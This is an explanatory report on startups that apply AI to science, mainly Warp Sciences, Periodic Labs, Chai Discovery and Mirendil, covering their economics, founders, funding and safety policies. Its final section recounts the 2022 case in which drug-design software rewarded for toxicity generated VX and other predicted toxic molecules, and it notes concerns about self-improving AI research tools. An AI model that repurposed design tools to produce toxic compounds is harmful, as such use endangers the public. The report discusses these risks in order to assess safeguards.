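The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* finds that AI has sped up early research but that clinical success rates remain close to those of conventional programmes.

### Starting more programmes

Cheaper synthesis could also let companies start more programmes, so more drugs would arrive each year even if each one took just as long. This would most help small companies and university groups that have a promising target but can't afford the chemistry.

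But somebody has to pay for the later stages. Vieira cites DiMasi's average costs for testing one small molecule: $25.5 million in phase 1, $50.4 million in phase 2 and $245.8 million in phase 3. Multiplied by the number of molecules in each phase of Paul's model, those costs come to about $840 million in human trials per approved drug. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that screening and lead optimization take up 21.5 per cent of the industry's research spending. If that share applied to Paul's $873 million, halving the cost of both would save about $94 million. That would pay for phase 2 trials of fewer than two more molecules, and a company needs to test nearly five in phase 2 for each approval.

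Staffing may also limit the number of programmes. Yu (2012), in *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline*, ran virtual projects through the early stages and found that beyond a certain number of scientists, adding more did not increase the number of candidates a research group produced per year. This result depended on Yu's assumption that people in larger groups spend more of their time on meetings and reports. Without a limit of this kind, output rose steadily with the number of scientists. A company that sent its synthesis to Warp could avoid some of that overhead, but it would still need people to choose the compounds and interpret the results.

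Extra programmes may also have a lower success rate, since companies presumably start with the targets they believe in most.

### What Warp would have to measure

The number of analogs Warp makes per week would be a poor measure of whether it speeds up drug development. A better measure is the time from a customer's first order to its choice of a drug candidate, tracked across all programmes, including those that never produce one. Warp should also record how long each batch spends in synthesis and testing, and how long Warp then waits for the customer's next designs, because if compounds arrive in one week instead of four but the customer's team still meets once a month, the programme may be no faster.

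For a fair comparison, customers could randomly assign similar projects to Warp or to a conventional contractor. Suppose the length of lead optimization has a standard deviation of ten months. Warp would then need about a dozen projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 12-month saving at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 45 in each to detect a six-month saving. A company with a few dozen customers could run that many projects within several years.

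Showing that the molecules are better would take far longer. Warp would have to follow its customers' candidates through animal studies and human trials, and the customers would have to share their results. By the same statistical standard, detecting a rise in phase 2 success from 34 to 50 per cent would take about 150 drugs in each group. At Paul's success rates, Warp would need to help produce about 400 candidates for 150 to reach phase 2, and each result would arrive about five years after the customer chose the candidate.

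## Other former OpenAI staff who founded science companies

Weil is one of at least three people who went straight from OpenAI to founding a company that applies AI to science. Liam Fedus left in March 2025 and started Periodic Labs, which looks for new materials. Weil left in April 2026. In July 2026 the press reported that Miles Wang, who worked on the cloning experiment with Red Queen Bio, was leaving to start a drug company. A fourth founder, Joshua Meier of Chai Discovery, had worked at OpenAI years earlier, but he worked for two other employers before starting his company.

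### Periodic Labs

Fedus, like Weil, gave up particle physics for software. He worked on a dark matter project at MIT, then joined Google Brain and, in 2022, OpenAI, according to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an account of a podcast interview with him. He helped create ChatGPT, and in October 2024 he took charge of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on huge amounts of text into a useful assistant. His co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. Cubuk told Physics Today in *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026) that he had expected to stay in academia until he saw how much time professors spent writing grant proposals.

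At DeepMind, Cubuk led GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023 and identified 380,000 as probably stable. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, a profile from the research arm of a venture capital firm, points out that GNoME only predicted materials, and that most predicted materials fail when someone tries to make them. Periodic aims to both predict materials and make them. Its main goal is a superconductor (a material that carries electricity without resistance) that works at higher temperatures than any known today. The highest temperature its founders cite for a superconductor at normal pressure is about 135 kelvin, or −138°C.

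Periodic's model reads the literature and runs simulations to narrow down the candidates. Robots make the most promising ones, instruments measure them, and the results go back into the model's training. The plan borrows from Fedus's work on ChatGPT. There, people compared pairs of answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to give each answer a score r. In the standard version of this method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

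1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores. Fedus said in the interview that these scores mostly capture style and intent, and are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Periodic wants to use measurements instead. If the model proposes a superconductor, the laboratory can make the material, cool it and test whether it superconducts.

Periodic Labs considers published data inadequate. a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs* gives the example of formation enthalpy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound. Reported values are so inconsistent that models trained on them predict new compounds poorly. Fedus was making this argument a year before Weil made it about drug chemistry.

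Periodic's laboratory, in Menlo Park, California, began with powder synthesis, in which a robot mixes powders in chosen proportions and heats them until they react. Cubuk has compared the dexterity required to that of airport coffee-making robots. Weighing powders is awkward, but the robot doesn't have to separate layers of liquid or push a needle through a rubber seal, so its job is much easier than the one Warp has chosen for its robots.

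Identifying what the furnace made is harder. Chemists shine X-rays on the powder, and layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect them strongly at the angles θ where nλ = 2d sin θ. Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays and n is a whole number. Every compound has its own pattern of peaks, but a furnace often produces a mixture whose patterns overlap. In 2023 a paper that Cubuk co-wrote reported that the A-Lab, a robotic powder laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a disordered form of a known compound for a new one.

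Periodic's first model, Neon, reads these X-ray patterns. The company released it in mid-September 2026, after training a model of about a trillion parameters on data from its own laboratory. 机器之心 reports that Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic had built. Reading these patterns was a sensible skill to start with after the A-Lab dispute, and the result is some evidence that laboratory data can give a model knowledge that the best general models lack. However, Neon may have had an advantage if the test patterns resembled its training data, so patterns measured by other laboratories on other instruments would be a fairer test. Periodic has not announced a new superconductor.

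Fedus also said that Periodic tried having its scientists wear GoPro cameras, but they didn't much like it, and the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Periodic mainly wanted to know each experiment's purpose, method and result, and a voice note can cover most of that. Warp can't switch as easily, because a robot can't learn from a voice note how hard to tighten a cap.

Weil blames a shortage of data for the slow progress in drug chemistry, but soon after Periodic's small laboratory started up, its scientists and engineers said they had more results than they could understand and needed help. Warp will probably take longer to reach that point, since a four-reaction synthesis produces results far more slowly than a furnace full of powders.

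Weil is also a personal investor in Transfyr, the company that uses sensors to record bench work. The investment fits his interest in the parts of experiments that don't get written down. He doesn't seem to have said publicly how much he invested or when, so the investment doesn't show whether he had the idea for Warp while he was still at OpenAI. Transfyr could become a supplier to Warp or a competitor.

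Warp sells molecules, while Periodic wants to sell AI models to companies that do their own materials research, and to train the models further on each customer's data. By March 2026, Periodic reportedly had revenue and early customers in the semiconductor industry, though it hasn't published its prices. It can choose its own experiments, including ones that will probably fail but would provide useful training data. Warp has less freedom because its customers pay for analogs they hope to use. But Warp can sell molecules made by hand from its first day, whereas Periodic needs a model good enough for customers to pay for.

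Periodic launched on 30 September 2025 with $300 million in funding at a $1.3 billion valuation. In May 2026, gentic.news' *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation*, citing Forbes, reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million more at a valuation of $7.5 billion. According to Contrary Research, nobody had confirmed by June that a new round had closed. The higher valuation would make Periodic worth nearly seven times as much as Schrödinger, a drug-simulation company that was worth $1.1 billion on the stock market in June and had revenue of $256 million the year before. Investors would be paying for a model that works across many industries, but Periodic's founders acknowledge that they don't yet know how well training on superconductors carries over even to magnets.

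### Chai Discovery and Miles Wang's company

Meier joined OpenAI in 2018, after Harvard, according to *Transforming Biology From Science To Engineering*, by Chai's investor Index Ventures. Another investor, General Catalyst, writes in *Our Investment in Chai Discovery* (2025) that he then went to Meta, where he co-led the development of ESM1, an early language model for proteins, and to the antibody company Absci. He and three others founded Chai in March 2024. Chai's science therefore seems to draw more on his work at Meta than on his work at OpenAI.

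Chai sells AI models that design molecules, mainly antibodies. Customers supply the structure of a target protein, and Chai's 2025 model, Chai-2, proposes antibodies that should bind to it. Chai reported that it tested up to 20 designs against each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of the targets. Contrary Research's *Chai Discovery* says discovering an antibody takes four to eight weeks with Chai-2, compared with 12 to 24 months by older methods. That would save 10 to 23 months, which is a lot for one stage but, as with lead optimization, a modest share of a programme that takes more than a decade.

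Chai is well ahead of Warp commercially. It made deals with Eli Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis in 2026, and in July it raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models*. Like Warp, Chai thinks it needs more data, and it plans to spend some of the money on acquiring it, according to Fenwick, the law firm that represented Chai. But it has won large customers without first building a robotic laboratory.

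Less is known about Wang's company. He left Harvard to join OpenAI in March 2024 and worked on reinforcement learning. The Next Web's *An OpenAI researcher is leaving to build a $2bn AI drug startup* cites two sources who told TechCrunch that the company might look for new uses for approved drugs and for drugs that failed in trials. Chemists have already optimized those molecules, so the company would have little need for a service like Warp's. Wang disputed both this description and the reported $2 billion valuation but gave no corrections, so neither is well established.

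| Company | Link to OpenAI | Field | Own laboratory | What it sells | What it has shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | Co-founder left in March 2025 | New materials | Yes, for robotic powder synthesis | AI models for materials research | A model that reads X-ray patterns |
| Warp Sciences | Chief executive left in April 2026 | Small-molecule drugs | Yes, with people doing much of the work at first | Making and testing analogs | No published results |
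| Miles Wang's company | Founder was leaving in July 2026 | Drugs, possibly new uses for old ones | None reported | No product when reported | No published results |
| Chai Discovery | Chief executive joined OpenAI in 2018 and left before working at Meta and Absci | Antibodies and other molecules | None reported | AI models for drug design | Antibodies that bound to half of 52 targets |

### Founders from other companies

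Three science founders in sixteen months is a small number for a company with thousands of employees. Former OpenAI staff have started more companies outside science, including Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Perplexity, Covariant, Eureka Labs, Applied Compute and Core Automation. Some are far larger than the science companies. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation.

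Jerry Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, helped conceive the Ginkgo study and had seen what a model could do with a robotic laboratory. But when he left OpenAI in January 2026, he chose to work on new ways of training AI. Barret Zoph, who ran post-training before Fedus, co-founded Thinking Machines with Luke Metz and others, but he and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. None of the founders of science companies appears to have returned.

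Other AI companies have also lost scientists to science startups. Periodic drew as much on DeepMind as on OpenAI, and Warp's technology chief came from Meta. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded Unreasonable Labs with Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT. Buehler told The Information that large language models can't make new scientific discoveries on their own, a claim that is hard to defend after this year's results in mathematics.

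Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to found Mirendil. Neyshabur's job there resembled Weil's at OpenAI, since he had co-led a team that aimed to build an AI scientist, according to Kleiner Perkins' *Mirendil*. In March 2026 The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* described the company as using AI to advance fields like biology and materials science. By June it was proposing to sell AI that does the work of an AI researcher, so that a university biology group, for example, could build its own model for finding drug targets without employing machine learning specialists. Neyshabur calls this "AI for AI for science", according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). Mirendil had about 20 people, like Warp at its launch, but it had no product, and its plan doesn't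 depend on running a wet lab.

The closest precedent for Weil's move comes from Meta. In August 2023 Meta disbanded a team of about a dozen scientists who had trained a language model for biology. Their leader, Alexander Rives, immediately founded EvolutionaryScale with a core group of them to continue the same research, according to Fortune (2024). Weil's team also lost its place in a reorganization, but he didn't continue its work. His three co-founders came from elsewhere, and he moved from a broad effort to help all scientists to one stage of drug chemistry. EvolutionaryScale gave up its independence in late 2025, when it joined Biohub, the research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

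Lila Sciences began at Flagship Pioneering, a Massachusetts firm that creates biotech companies in-house and started Moderna, rather than at a frontier AI company. Flagship founded it in 2023 to combine AI with automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials. By October 2025 Lila had raised about $550 million, more than Periodic and Warp combined. Lila was two years old when Fedus left OpenAI, so the idea that scientific AI needs its own laboratory can't have started with him or Weil.

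### Why they didn't do it inside OpenAI

The best-documented explanation is that OpenAI didn't want to run laboratories. Weil told TBPN in January 2026 that the company would work with existing ones instead. Besides Ginkgo and Red Queen Bio, it has worked with Molecule.one, whose AI system, Maria, runs chemistry experiments in an automated laboratory. In OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*, GPT-5.4 generated research proposals, and human chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test. Maria turned them into detailed instructions, ran thousands of experiments and sent the results back to GPT-5.4. One proposal that surprised the chemists was to add mild oxidants such as TEMPO to improve the Chan-Lam reaction, which uses copper to join a nitrogen compound to a carbon ring.

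This is much closer to Warp's work than Ginkgo's protein recipes were, because the experiments made sulfonamides, a group of compounds that includes many medicines. It also weakens the case for owning a laboratory, because OpenAI got thousands of reaction results, presumably including many failures, by working with a company that already had the equipment. Owning a laboratory, which Fedus considers non-negotiable, lets a company decide what to record and which experiments to run first, but a well-written contract could provide some of that control.

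OpenAI also invests in science companies. It led a $15 million round for Red Queen Bio in November 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) lists it among Chai's existing investors. It has been less consistent about backing companies founded by former staff. When Fedus resigned, he wrote that OpenAI planned to invest in his company and work with it. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI had considered joining Periodic's first round, but Wilson Sonsini (2025), Periodic's law firm, does not name it among the investors. The only reported investment in Warp from anyone at OpenAI is Sarah Friar's own money.

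Money can't have been the main obstacle to running a laboratory at OpenAI, although companies built around products are also often said to give laboratories too little money and patience. Warp's entire funding equals less than 2 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. A lack of patience is more plausible, given that OpenAI closed Prism within twelve weeks and Meta gave up its protein team during a round of cost-cutting. But Fedus left OpenAI more than a year before the reorganization, when the company's interest in science was growing. Start-up investors have limited patience too. Contrary Research thinks the main risk to Periodic is that valuable discoveries won't come quickly enough to justify further funding. Alphabet, meanwhile, has many products and has backed the drug company Isomorphic Labs since 2021.

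Investors may simply pay more for founders with famous employers. The first funding rounds of these companies allow a rough check:

| Company | Where the founders came from | First round |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | $300 million |
| Warp Sciences | OpenAI, Meta, Devoted Health and Terremoto | $215 million |
| Lila Sciences | Created by Flagship Pioneering | $200 million |
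| Mirendil | Mainly Anthropic | $200 million |
| EvolutionaryScale | Meta | $142 million |
| Radical AI | Outside the large AI companies | $55 million |
| Chai Discovery | Included a former OpenAI and Meta researcher | $30 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | MIT and Google DeepMind | $13.5 million |

Radical AI is the best comparison with Periodic, because it also uses AI and robots to discover materials and started a year earlier. Periodic raised more than five times as much. Some of that difference probably reflects the founders' reputations, though Fedus and Cubuk also have unusual experience that would be valuable wherever they had worked. OpenAI's name doesn't seem to matter much, since Mirendil and Lila each raised $200 million without a founder known for working there. A job at a leading AI company isn't enough to raise a large sum either, as Unreasonable Labs found. Timing mattered too,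 since Chai raised its $30 million in 2024, before investors were putting hundreds of millions into new science companies.

Several of these deals involve the same investors. Andreessen Horowitz led Periodic's round and co-led Mirendil's. Lightspeed led Warp's round and was reportedly discussing Wang's. The apparent movement among researchers may partly reflect two or three venture firms repeatedly backing the same idea.

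There is less evidence that the founders left because they wanted to own their companies. Warp's investors received about a quarter of the company, leaving the founders and staff with shares worth roughly $650 million on paper. That is a strong incentive, but Weil and Fedus presumably already held valuable OpenAI shares, and neither has publicly given money as a reason. Control may have mattered more to Weil. He had handed over OpenAI's product organization in 2025, and his science team lasted less than eight months.

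Mirendil's independence is one of its selling points. a16z's *Investing in Mirendil* argues that the big AI companies have built tools for automating AI research but have little reason to sell them to competitors. This argument doesn't apply to Warp, because OpenAI already sells GPT-Rosalind to drug companies and gains if they use it more.

These explanations can all be true. OpenAI preferred to work with other people's laboratories, so someone who wanted to run one had to leave, and investors' enthusiasm made leaving easy. Both could be true even if OpenAI had not lost interest in science.

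### Safety rules outside a frontier lab

OpenAI restricts who may use GPT-Rosalind, but those restrictions cover only its own models. They don't follow its former employees to their next company.

Warp does not appear to have published any policy on which molecules it will refuse to make or let its own AI models design, or on how it checks its customers. Periodic, Chai, Lila and Mirendil don't seem to have published anything as specific as OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind. These companies may have internal rules, and Warp, with 20 employees and no announced customers, has had little time to write public ones. Still, Warp raised $215 million to automate the making of new, biologically active compounds, and outsiders have no way to judge its precautions.

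Software for designing drugs can also design poisons. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported changing its drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. The company made none of them. Doing so would have required skilled chemists and a laboratory, both of which a contract laboratory supplies.

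Today, a chemist at a contract research organization looks at each structure before making it and would probably recognize a nerve agent. If robots eventually start syntheses overnight, Warp will need software to do that check. Comparing each structure with a list of banned chemicals is easy but misses new compounds, which are what Warp's customers order. Predicting toxicity would catch more, but it would also flag many legitimate drugs, especially cancer drugs. Warp would therefore also have to verify its customers' identities and have a chemist review doubtful orders.

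Warp is subject to the same chemical weapons and drug laws as any other American chemistry laboratory. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the law that implements it prohibit making nerve agents, except in small amounts for purposes such as medical research or protection against them. A laboratory also needs a federal registration to make controlled drugs such as fentanyl. These laws don't restrict what a laboratory's AI models may suggest.

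Laws on frontier models are unlikely to fill that gap. California's, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only those with revenue above $500 million have to publish a safety framework. A specialized chemistry model would probably need far less computing, and Warp's revenue is far below that threshold. If Warp uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it has to accept that company's terms, and the model may refuse some requests. Warp can decide what its model refuses if it builds its own on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

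A small company can still set public limits. When EvolutionaryScale released an open version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024, it said it had trained the model without sequences from viruses or from a government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Warp could do something similar for chemistry, such as publishing the classes of compound it won't make and the checks each order has to pass, without revealing anything about its customers' molecules.

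Mirendil intends to sell other organizations AI that can do advanced AI research, which raises a different concern. Anthropic has described AI that improves itself as a potential danger, and its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing services. a16z notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 release blocked advanced AI research, as well as help with bioweapons and cyberattacks. Mirendil's founders call such AI the "shortest path" to faster science and say that people can supervise it, but they don't appear to have published a plan for doing so.
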